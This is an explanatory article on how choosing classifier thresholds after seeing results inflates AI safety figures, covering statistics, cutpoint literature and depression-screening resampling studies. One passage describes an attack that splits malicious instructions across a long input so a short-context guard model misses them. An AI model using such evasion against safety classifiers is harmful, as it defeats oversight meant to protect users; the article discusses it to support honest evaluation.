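# Thresholds chosen after the results: how much they inflate AI safety claims

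## Thresholds, and the freedom to choose them

Evidence that an AI system is safe is usually a number. For example, a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, or a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tests. Each number depends on a cutoff that somebody chose, such as how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, or how bad an answer must be before it counts as misbehaviour. Post hoc threshold selection means choosing that cutoff after seeing the results used to support the claim. When a cutoff fits one batch of data very well, some of that fit is due to chance and won't carry over to the next batch. The system will therefore tend to score lower next time, even if neither it nor its users have changed, and anyone relying on the number needs to know how much lower.

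### One classifier, three claims

A safety classifier is a program that reads the prompts people send to a language model, or the model's replies, and flags the harmful ones. It usually gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold, τ. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of an item x as s(x), and the classifier's answer is 1 (flag it) if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful items through.

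Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 20 prompts that human reviewers have already labelled, 10 harmful and 10 harmless, and gets these scores:

- Harmful: 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30
- Harmless: 0.70, 0.62, 0.50, 0.41, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | A claim the developer could make |
|---|---|---|---|
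| 0.71 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No false alarms |
| 0.55 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Catches most attacks, with few false alarms |
| 0.25 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Catches every attack |

All three claims are true of these 20 prompts, and the classifier is the same in each row.

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. At a threshold of 0.55, sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%, and that pair is the classifier's operating point. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher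 in 89 of the 100 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing one after seeing the results can't inflate it. But deploying a classifier requires a threshold, and many published figures depend on one. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health. Accuracy can hide large differences in the kinds of errors a classifier makes. In the example, it is 80% at thresholds of both 0.55 and 0.71, though the classifier misses twice as many attacks at 0.71.

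With ten harmless prompts, the false positive rate can only move in jumps of ten percentage points. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, describes an error caused by software that ignores such jumps. Public code had reported a false positive rate of 50% for a simple text-similarity classifier at a threshold of 0.5. A direct count showed that the classifier flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. The code had drawn a straight line between two points on the ROC curve and taken a value from that line that no actual decision rule produced.

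### Cutoffs in certificates and evaluations

Formal certificates have cutoffs too. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function h that assigns a number to every state a machine can be in. For a car on a race track, the state is its position, heading, speed and turn rate. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. The certificate is valid if the safe set contains no forbidden state and if, from every state in it, some way of driving keeps the car in the set. A region where a function is at or above a chosen value is called a level set (strictly, a superlevel set).

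When h is exact, the level is zero and there is nothing to choose. But a neural network only approximates h, so a state it places slightly above zero may be unsafe, and engineers raise the level to some δ > 0 to leave a margin. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes δ from data. The user picks ε, the largest tolerable probability that a state in the set is unsafe, and β, the tolerable chance that the guarantee itself fails. According to *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), β can easily be made as small as 10⁻¹⁶, because it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The choices with practical consequences are therefore ε and δ.

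For language models, the cutoff may be a confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. It starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical method for counts. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the upper bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 harmless answers, the bound is 0.53% at 99% confidence, 0.37% at 95% and 0.30% at 90%. A developer who wants to claim "below 0.4%" can choose 95% confidence after seeing the count.

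An evaluation has a threshold, the score at which a model passes, fails or gives cause for concern. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds, the software that turns a bare model into an agent, change measured safety. The preregistered plan treated any change within ±2 percentage points as no real difference. Two scaffolds lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points and met that standard. A third, which splits a task among copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points and did not. None of the three would have met a margin of ±0.5 points, and all of them would have met one of ±10.

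The word "level" is also used in comparisons. A classifier that flags more attacks than another may just flag more of everything, so researchers hold one quantity equal across classifiers and compare another. The value held equal, usually the false positive rate, is called an iso-level. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) at false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

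The level at which two systems are matched can favour one of them as easily as a threshold can. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for hazards, compares its screening gate with each language model at that model's false positive rate. Under one way of reading its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 1.5% of harmless records and 28.1% of hazardous ones, while the gate caught 92.1% of hazardous records at the same false positive rate. Under another reading, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 37.6% of harmless records and 83.2% of hazardous ones, while the gate caught 99.8%. The second comparison is much less informative, because any gate with an AUROC this high catches nearly everything when it is allowed to flag a third of the harmless records.

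### Choices that don't feel like choices

Psychologists call this sort of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", a term that *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) coined for the many decisions in collecting and analysing data that researchers seldom make beforehand. In one of its examples, roughly 30 psychology articles used different thresholds for excluding responses as "too fast", such as the fastest 2.5% or anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the nicer result. Simmons and colleagues attribute this habit to ambiguity and the wish for a finding, and explicitly not to malice.

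AI experiments allow at least as much freedom. Gringras listed 29 such degrees of freedom in a single safety study, and found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Trying another option also takes very little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate), and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. AI agents can make these choices too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got agents to report opposing conclusions from the same data just by giving them different personas.

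All this can sound like an accusation of trying everything and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the trouble arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Write y for the data, T for the test and φ for all the choices about exclusions, groupings and measures. They distinguish four procedures:

1. There is only one possible test, T(y).
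2. The researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ).
3. The researcher computes one test, but would have computed a different one had the data come out differently: T(y; φ(y)).
4. The researcher computes many tests and reports the best: T(y; φ_best(y)).

People accused of fishing (procedure 4) truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis, and conclude that they followed procedure 2. Gelman and Loken think most of them followed procedure 3. One of their cases is a paper reporting that women wear red or pink more often at peak fertility, which it defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the other days. The first paper combined red with pink, but a result for pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Each choice seemed obvious given the data. Gelman and Loken call this a garden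 of forking paths, because the analyst runs one analysis without noticing the choices that led to it.

The developer with 20 prompts can end up following procedure 3 without testing a range of thresholds. The developer looks at the scores, sees a gap between 0.70 and 0.74 with no harmless prompt above it, and sensibly sets the threshold at 0.71. With a different 20 prompts, the gap would have been somewhere else, and the developer would have set the threshold there for an equally sensible reason.

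Gelman and Loken judge an analysis partly by what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. They grant that this looks odd, but a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) is already a statement about data that did not occur. Safety claims also concern unseen data, since a false positive rate is only of interest for prompts that haven't arrived yet. A stronger objection is that a paper should report what its authors found, whatever they had expected. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with that, as long as researchers who abandon their planned analysis also give up the p-value. They also say that forking paths would do little harm where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

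### What counts as inflation

Inflation is the claimed figure minus what the same system would score, by the same rule, on fresh data of the same kind. For error rates, the subtraction is reversed because lower figures look better. For example, the developer set the threshold of 0.71 just above the highest-scoring of ten harmless prompts. An eleventh harmless prompt from the same source is as likely as any of the other ten to score highest, so it has about a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above them all. A developer who sets thresholds this way would claim to flag 0% of harmless prompts but can expect to flag around 9% of new ones.

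The words "of the same kind" matter because a system can perform worse than expected for reasons unrelated to how the threshold was chosen. One is distribution shift, a change in the data, as when a classifier tuned on tidy exam-style questions meets real users, who write in slang and paste in parts of spreadsheets. *Beyond AUROC* keeps this apart from threshold-setting by running two checks. One uses prompts from a curated collection both to set the threshold and to test it, and the other uses prompts from real users for both.

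Another is an adversary who adapts. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads malicious instructions across a long input, so that a guard model with a short context window never processes enough of them at once. In one layout, the attack got past Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time. Testing on new data of the same kind as the old would not have revealed this weakness.

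Published drops in performance often mix these causes. Neves and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful). On 50 prompts, their classifier scored 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the best value in a sweep over those same prompts. On 200 prompts from a public benchmark, it scored 0.71. The drop of 0.21 may not all be inflation, because the two sets of prompts came from different sources. A language model wrote the 50 prompts and may have reproduced publicly known attacks, a leak that Neves and colleagues declare. The 0.71 is also the best value in a second sweep, reached at a threshold of 0.80, so the benchmark score at 0.65 could only have been the same or lower.

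Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) separate the effect of threshold choice from that of distribution shift more cleanly in *SAFETY SENTRY*. Their guard model decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action or must ask a human first, and it refuses harmful actions outright. A threshold of 0.68, picked from a sweep on the test set of 1,436 records, gave 91.02% accuracy. In a rerun, they chose the threshold on separate development data, using a criterion declared beforehand, and froze it at 0.65. Accuracy was 91.09%, so any inflation in the first figure was too small to detect. On records from an email service held out of training, the same frozen threshold gave 84.85% accuracy. That six-point drop is due to distribution shift, which careful threshold selection does not prevent.

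### Tuning is allowed

Somebody has to set the threshold, and keeping the usual default of 0.5 is no more principled than changing it. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in South-East Asian languages, F1 for two of the models peaked at a threshold near 0.1, so the default understated how well they could perform. Sometimes the threshold can be set without any test results, based only on how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues give the standard result that if scores are accurate probabilities, and a false alarm has weight c and a miss has weight 1 − c, the best threshold is c. Someone who considers a missed attack four times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt should therefore flag every prompt that scores 0.2 or higher.

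Most developers tune on data instead, which is fine as long as they don't measure performance on the same data. The usual solution is to choose the threshold on a calibration set, then measure performance once on a separate test set. The test result may well be worse. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and of instructions hidden in a model's input, set its threshold to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. On test data, one version flagged 6% of harmless text, sixty times that limit. The 6% is still a fair measurement, because the test data wasn't used to choose the threshold.

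A threshold set on a separate calibration set can still be imprecise. *BioFirewall* had 362 harmless records, so only about four of them determined where a 1% threshold fell, and replacing one or two could have moved it noticeably.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can be harmless when a proof supports it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, certify regions from which a controlled system, such as a pendulum balanced upright, returns to rest. Each region consists of the states where a learned function V is below a level c. They verify the system first, compute a bound c* from the result, and then pick c just under c*. This doesn't inflate the claim, because a single proof covers every level between 0 and c*.

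## How much the best of many choices flatters: the mathematics

Most thresholds have no such proof. Without one, the best of several results on the same data is too high on average, even if each measurement is unbiased. Statisticians have calculated by how much, mostly for business decisions and cancer research, and their findings apply directly to thresholds.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

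*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. This person should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose option i has a true value v(i) and a measured value m(i), which is the true value plus noise that averages zero. Let c be the option with the highest measured value and b the option with the highest true value.

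1. m(c) ≥ m(b), because c has the highest measurement.
2. v(c) ≤ v(b), because b has the highest true value.
3. Subtracting, m(c) − v(c) ≥ m(b) − v(b).
4. Option b is the same whatever the data turn out to be, so m(b) − v(b) averages zero. The winner's excess, m(c) − v(c), therefore averages zero or more.

Step 1 also implies that the winning measurement is, on average, at least v(b), so it tends to overstate even what the best option could deliver.

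The size of the excess depends on the number of options. If k options are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance that all k measurements fall below x is F(x)^k, where F(x) is the chance that any one of them does. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. For errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, Smith and Winkler calculated that the winner's average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same formula gives 1.87 with twenty.

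Now take a developer with 50 harmful prompts and 20 configurations of a classifier, for instance 20 wordings of the instructions to a language-model judge. Each configuration would catch 80% of harmful prompts in the long run. On 50 prompts the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 looks 1.87 times that, or about 10.6 points, too good. The developer reports roughly 90% and gets 80% on fresh prompts. With 1,000 harmful prompts the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the excess to about 2.4. (The normal curve exaggerates a little here, since a rate of 80% has less room above it than below. An exact binomial calculation gives 9.9 points for the 50 prompts.)

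These figures assume that the errors in the 20 configurations' scores are unrelated. But the configurations are usually tested on the same 50 prompts, and an unusually easy batch raises all their scores together. This shared luck gives no configuration an edge over the others, so it doesn't add to the excess from picking the best one. If the errors of every two configurations have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 10.6 points to 7.5.

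### Sweeping one threshold

Twenty thresholds on one classifier differ from each other much less than 20 classifiers do. Moving the threshold from 0.55 to 0.60 changes the decision only for prompts that score between those values. The chance errors at neighbouring thresholds are therefore nearly the same. If the true sensitivities at two thresholds are 80% and 75%, the errors have a correlation of 0.87. If they are 80% and 50%, the correlation is still 0.5.

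Developers sweep thresholds to find the best value of a measure that balances false positives against false negatives, such as accuracy, F1 or Youden's index (sensitivity minus the false positive rate). They don't maximise sensitivity alone, because the lowest threshold always gives the highest sensitivity.

Suppose a classifier gives random scores to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so that its true Youden's index is zero at every threshold. At a single threshold, fixed in advance to flag about half of all prompts, the measured index averages zero with a standard error of 10 points. The best of 20 unrelated useless classifiers, each measured once at such a threshold, would average 18.7 points. If the developer instead tries every possible threshold on one useless classifier and keeps the best result, the measured index averages 11.6 points. A full sweep therefore inflates the index about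 as much as picking the best of five unrelated classifiers, however finely the developer divides the range.

### A bound that holds at every threshold

There is also a guarantee that covers all thresholds at once, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Write F(x) for the true share of harmful prompts scoring x or less, and Fₙ(x) for the share in a sample of n. Measured sensitivity is one minus the sample share below the threshold, so the largest gap between Fₙ and F is also the largest error in sensitivity at any threshold. The three mathematicians proved in 1956 that large gaps are exponentially unlikely, but left a constant in the formula unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the constant and showed that nobody can improve on it:

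P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. We can therefore be 95% confident that measured sensitivity is within 13.6 points of the truth at every threshold if there are 100 harmful prompts, and within 4.3 points if there are 1,000. The bound holds however many thresholds a developer tries, because the number of thresholds doesn't appear in the formula. The same bound works for the false positive rate, with n as the number of harmless prompts. If the only concern is overestimating sensitivity, the one-sided version gives 12.2 and 3.9 points.

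Choosing the threshold after seeing the results requires a wider margin of error, but not drastically wider. For a single threshold fixed in advance, with sensitivity near 80%, the usual 95% margin is about 7.8 percentage points on 100 prompts and 2.5 on 1,000. The bound that covers all thresholds is about 1.7 times as wide.

However, the guarantee applies to only one fixed way of scoring. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions or retrains the classifier has a new set of scores, which needs its own guarantee. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the configurations. For 20 configurations, each with a full sweep of thresholds, the margin on 100 prompts grows from 13.6 points to 18.3.

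The larger drawback is that the margin is equally wide everywhere. Safety classifiers usually operate at low false positive rates, where a margin of 13.6 points is too wide to be useful. If the measured rate on 100 harmless prompts is 1%, the true rate could be as high as 14.6%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 18,000 harmless prompts. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves a local version whose margin varies across the score range, so it can be tighter where few items lie. For one common way of setting a threshold, an exact calculation gives an even tighter margin.

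### Setting the false positive rate on the test data

Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of 1%. They rank 100 harmless prompts by score, put the threshold just above the second-highest, and report that the classifier flags 1 harmless prompt in 100.

A new harmless prompt's score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 gaps around the 100 scores, by the same reasoning that gave 1 in 11 for ten prompts. Two of those gaps lie above the threshold, one on each side of the highest score. The chance of flagging the new prompt is therefore 2/101, or 1.98%, nearly double the claimed rate.

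That is the average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn. For any particular test set, the true rate depends on the second-highest score. Across test sets, it follows a Beta(2, 99) distribution, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%. The true rate has a 74% chance of exceeding the claimed 1% and a 40% chance of exceeding 2%.

The exact position of the threshold matters, because a range of thresholds would flag exactly 1 of the 100 prompts. If the threshold equals the highest score, only one gap lies above it. The true rate then follows Beta(1, 100), with a mean of 0.99%, and the claim would be accurate on average. But developers have good reason to choose the lower end of that range, because a lower threshold catches more attacks.

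In general, a threshold just low enough to flag k of n harmless prompts has an expected false positive rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1). The distortion shrinks quickly as the count grows. If the developer had flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the expected rate would be 1.10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%.

Developers who report an upper bound as well as the rate can still make a valid claim when the data determined the threshold, as long as they decided beforehand how many prompts to flag. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for 1 flagged prompt in 100 is the same 4.7%, so "below 4.7% with 95% confidence" remains valid. A developer who looks at the scores and then decides whether to flag one, three or six prompts loses this guarantee.

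### Searching for the significant cutpoint

Sometimes the reported result is a p-value rather than a percentage. This has long been familiar in cancer research, where researchers measure a tumour marker, a substance that may predict how long patients survive, and look for a cutpoint that divides patients into high and low risk. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) describes a popular method in which the researcher tries each observed value as the cutpoint, compares survival in the two resulting groups, and reports the cutpoint with the smallest p-value. Researchers usually call this cutpoint "optimal", but Altman prefers to call the approach the minimum P-value method. A safety team would use the same method if it tried every cutoff on a harm score and reported the one at which a new model differed most clearly from the old one.

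Miller and Siegmund worked out the theory in 1982 for a simple case, a two-by-two table that counts the observations above and below the cutpoint in two samples. They showed that the usual critical values are invalid when researchers choose the cutpoint that maximises the chi-square statistic, which measures the difference between the samples, and they tabulated correct ones. *Maximally Selected Rank Statistics* (Lausen and Schumacher, 1992) extended the theory to tests based on ranks, including tests for survival data in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their version lets researchers restrict the search to an inner part of the marker's range, which avoids comparing a handful of patients with everyone else.

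The best-known warning is *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994). Altman's later letter repeats its figure: for a marker that predicts nothing, choosing the "optimal" cutpoint yields a significant result around 40% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Other simulations support this, but they also show that the rate depends on how many cutpoints the researcher tries. *Why do so many prognostic factors fail to pan out?* (Hilsenbeck, Clark and McGuire, 1992) found about 25% with 10 cutpoints and 38% with 50, rising towards 50% as the number of cutpoints approached the number of patients. *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers* (Polley and Dignam, 2021) simulated 300 patients, left out the lowest and highest tenth of marker values, and got 37.3% with 50 cutpoints and 43.3% with 300.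 Changing the number of patients made hardly any difference. More data fixed the other problems but not this one, because a p-value already allows for sample size but not for trying many cutpoints.

If these tests were independent, trying 10 cutpoints would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and trying 50 would give at least one 92% of the time. The simulated rates are much lower because neighbouring cutpoints share most of their patients, just as neighbouring thresholds share most of their prompts.

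#### Correcting the p-value

Because the theory gives the distribution of the largest test statistic, a researcher can correct the smallest p-value after the fact. For a search over the middle 80% of the marker's range, Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, give a short version of the formula, which they take from Altman and colleagues. It is valid for smallest p-values between 0.0001 and 0.1:

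corrected p = −1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 × ln p)

A smallest p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.49 when corrected for the search, so it is no evidence of an effect. The smallest p-value must be about 0.002 for the corrected value to be 0.05, and a wider search requires an even smaller one. *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2006) gives a requirement of about 0.001 when the search covers the middle 90% of values.

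In their example, Williams and colleagues looked for how many hours before surgery patients had to stop taking a blood-pressure drug to make dangerously low pressure less likely. The smallest p-value among 27 cutpoints was 0.020, and the correction raised it to 0.339. The Bonferroni method, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would have given 0.54 because it ignores the overlap between cutpoints.

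Published findings often lose significance after this correction. Altman looked through a few recent issues of one cancer journal and found a paper whose p-values for two markers rose from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06 when corrected. Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from the texture of medical scans, and none of the results they could correct stayed significant. Cutpoints were only part of the problem in those studies, because they tested an average of 38 hypotheses each and the correction accounted for that too.

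Strong effects can survive correction for trying many cutpoints. Polley and Dignam tried 200 cutpoints for a blood measure of inflammation in breast cancer patients and got p-values from nearly 0 to 0.53. The smallest stayed far below 0.001 after correction.

#### What the correction costs

A stricter test misses more real effects. In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher simulated studies of 100 patients in which a high marker value raised the risk of death by about 65%. The uncorrected method detected the effect in 90.8% of studies and the corrected one in 44.9%. But the uncorrected method also reported an effect in 43.2% of studies where none existed, so a fairer comparison is with a researcher who fixed the right cutpoint in advance. By the standard formula for such tests, that researcher would have detected the effect about 70% of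 the time. Searching for the cutpoint and correcting for the search therefore lowers the detection rate by roughly 25 percentage points.

The correction repairs the p-value but not the estimated difference between the groups, which chance has also exaggerated at the cutpoint with the smallest p-value. Lausen and Schumacher (1996), in *Evaluating the effect of optimized cutoff values*, confirmed this overestimation by simulation. Holländer and colleagues give a real example, a marker of cell division in 109 breast cancer patients. At the best cutpoint, patients with high values had 2.37 times the risk of relapse or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 4.43. Correcting the estimate and the interval for the search gave 2.10, with an interval from 0.74 to 5.97. The estimate fell only a little, but the corrected interval includes 1, the value at which the marker makes no difference.

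Researchers can avoid both problems by splitting the data. When Hilsenbeck and colleagues chose the cutpoint on one half of their simulated patients and tested it once on the other half, the false positive rate stayed at 5%, however many cutpoints they had tried. But each half contains fewer patients, so real effects are again harder to detect. Cross-validation reduces this loss. The researcher chooses a cutpoint on each half, applies it to the other half, and then analyses all the patients together. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint*, compared this with the corrected search. For larger effects, the search had about 10% more power but overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by 5% at most. For small effects, cross-validation also had more power. It is therefore the better choice for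 anyone who cares about the size of an effect and not just whether it exists.

### What makes the excess large or small

The noise in a simple rate such as sensitivity depends mostly on the number of items in the relevant class, which is often the rare one. If only 50 of the 10,000 prompts in a test set are harmful, its sensitivity figure is as noisy as one from 50 prompts. The table uses the normal approximation to show by how many percentage points the best of several equally good, unrelated configurations overstates a true sensitivity of 80%.

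| Configurations tried | 50 harmful items | 200 harmful items | 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the excess. Sample size probably also explains why Chen and colleagues found no detectable inflation, because with 1,436 records, the standard error of their accuracy figure was under 0.8 points.

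The number of choices matters less than people tend to assume, because each added choice inflates the best score by less than the one before. On 50 items, having a second configuration to choose from adds 3.2 points, while going from 20 configurations to 100 adds only 3.6. The inflation also depends on how unrelated the choices are. A hundred neighbouring thresholds may amount to a handful of independent tries. Swapping the judge model or redefining what counts as harmful changes the decision on many items at once, so a few such choices can inflate the score more than a long sweep of thresholds.

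Finally, the excess depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. When the three were equal, the winner's excess was 0.85 standard errors. With gaps of one standard error it was 0.54, and with gaps of two it was 0.21, because the truly best option then won 92% of the time. (Their original paper gave 0.22 for gaps of one standard error because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007.) On 50 harmful prompts, three configurations whose true sensitivities are 5.7 points (one standard error) apart would still produce an excess of about 3 points.

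Thresholds near the optimum are usually close to the equal case, since performance tends to level off around its peak. A sweep inflates the result most there, relative to the noise in the data, but any of these thresholds would perform about as well on fresh data. A developer who picks one of them in advance therefore loses very little real performance.

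## Cutoffs in medical tests: resampling and simulation studies

The figures so far come mostly from formulas and simulated data, but medical researchers have also measured the bias on real people. A study of a medical test often reports the test's accuracy at whichever cutoff worked best on its own patients. To measure how much this overstates the test's accuracy, researchers need a pool of patients far larger than any one study. They can then draw small studies from the pool at random and compare the accuracy at each study's best cutoff with the accuracy in the whole pool.

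### A population of 44,503

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, did this for the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on symptoms of depression. Scores run from 0 to 27, and clinicians traditionally count 10 or more as a positive result. The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the pool as if it were an entire population. The best cutoff in this population, by Youden's index, was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity (the share of people without depression who test negative, or 100% minus the false positive rate) of 82.0%. It probably differed from the usual 10 because the pool mixed different kinds of interview and ignored the original studies' sampling weights. The difference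 matters little here because the researchers wanted to measure a bias, not advise doctors.

They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people). Each sample stood for one study. In each sample, they found the cutoff with the highest Youden's index and recorded the accuracy at that cutoff.

With 100 participants, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 across samples. It was 8 in only 17% of samples, and 7, 8 or 9 in 45%. With 1,000 participants, it ranged from 5 to 11 and was 7, 8 or 9 in 79% of samples, though it was 8 in only 33%.

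The table shows how far the average sample's figures were above or below the population's 80.4% and 82.0%, in percentage points.

| Participants per sample | Sensitivity, best cutoff in the sample | Specificity, best cutoff in the sample | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 | Specificity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
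| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With the cutoff fixed at 8, the average error was under one point at every sample size. Fixing the cutoff removes the bias but does not reduce the chance error in any one small study, which is still large.

These figures don't quite measure inflation as defined earlier, because Levis and colleagues compared accuracy at each sample's chosen cutoff with the population's accuracy at 8. When the chosen cutoff is 5, the reported sensitivity is high partly because 5 really is a more sensitive cutoff. Youden's index avoids this problem because no cutoff has a higher index in the population than 8. A sample's index therefore overstates what its cutoff would achieve on new patients by at least the amount it exceeds the population's index at 8. This minimum, found by adding the sensitivity and specificity errors, averages 7.0 points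 with 100 participants, 4.6 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.2 with 1,000. Sensitivity was also overstated on average in samples where the chosen cutoff was 8, for which the comparison is exact.

The average specificity looks more accurate than the individual estimates are, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Samples that picked a cutoff of 5 or lower reported a specificity 16 to 17 points below the population figure, and samples that picked 11 or higher reported a specificity 9 to 11 points above it. Someone reading a single small study sees one of these results rather than the average.

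#### Why sensitivity suffers most

In a sample of 100, only about 10 people were depressed. Each of them therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points of sensitivity, while each person without depression accounts for only about 1.1 points of specificity. Lowering the cutoff to catch one more depressed person raises Youden's index even if it also adds eight false alarms, so the cutoff with the highest index depends largely on how those 10 or so people happened to score.

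At a fixed cutoff of 8, the standard error in such a sample is about 12.6 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. Choosing the cutoff with the highest total of the two will therefore mostly select sensitivity figures that are high by chance. Levis and colleagues mention a second reason, which is that the scores of depressed people followed a bell curve, while those of the others bunched at the low end with a long tail upwards.

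Several of the same researchers had already run this experiment on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for pregnant women and women who have recently given birth, using data on 13,255 participants. With samples of 100, the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was overestimated by about 7 percentage points on average, according to Levis and colleagues' summary. With samples of 1,000, the cutoff ranged from 8 to 13 and the overestimate fell to about 1 percentage point. Specificity was underestimated by about 1 percentage point at every sample size. The share of samples with the same best cutoff as the population, 11, rose from 30% to 71%.

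### Simulated patients

Simulations let researchers change one feature of the data at a time. Leeflang (2008), in *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, generated test results from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, one centred on 100 for healthy people and one on 120 for people with a disease. The best cutoff is then 110, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. Each scenario had 2,000 simulated studies. With 20 healthy and 20 diseased people per study, the median reported sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. With 100 of each, they were both 86%.

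Both measures were inflated here because the two groups were the same size. When Leeflang reduced the diseased group to 10% of the total, the typical bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity. When 90% had the disease, it was 2.2 points for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity. The bias was larger for the measure that depends on the smaller group.

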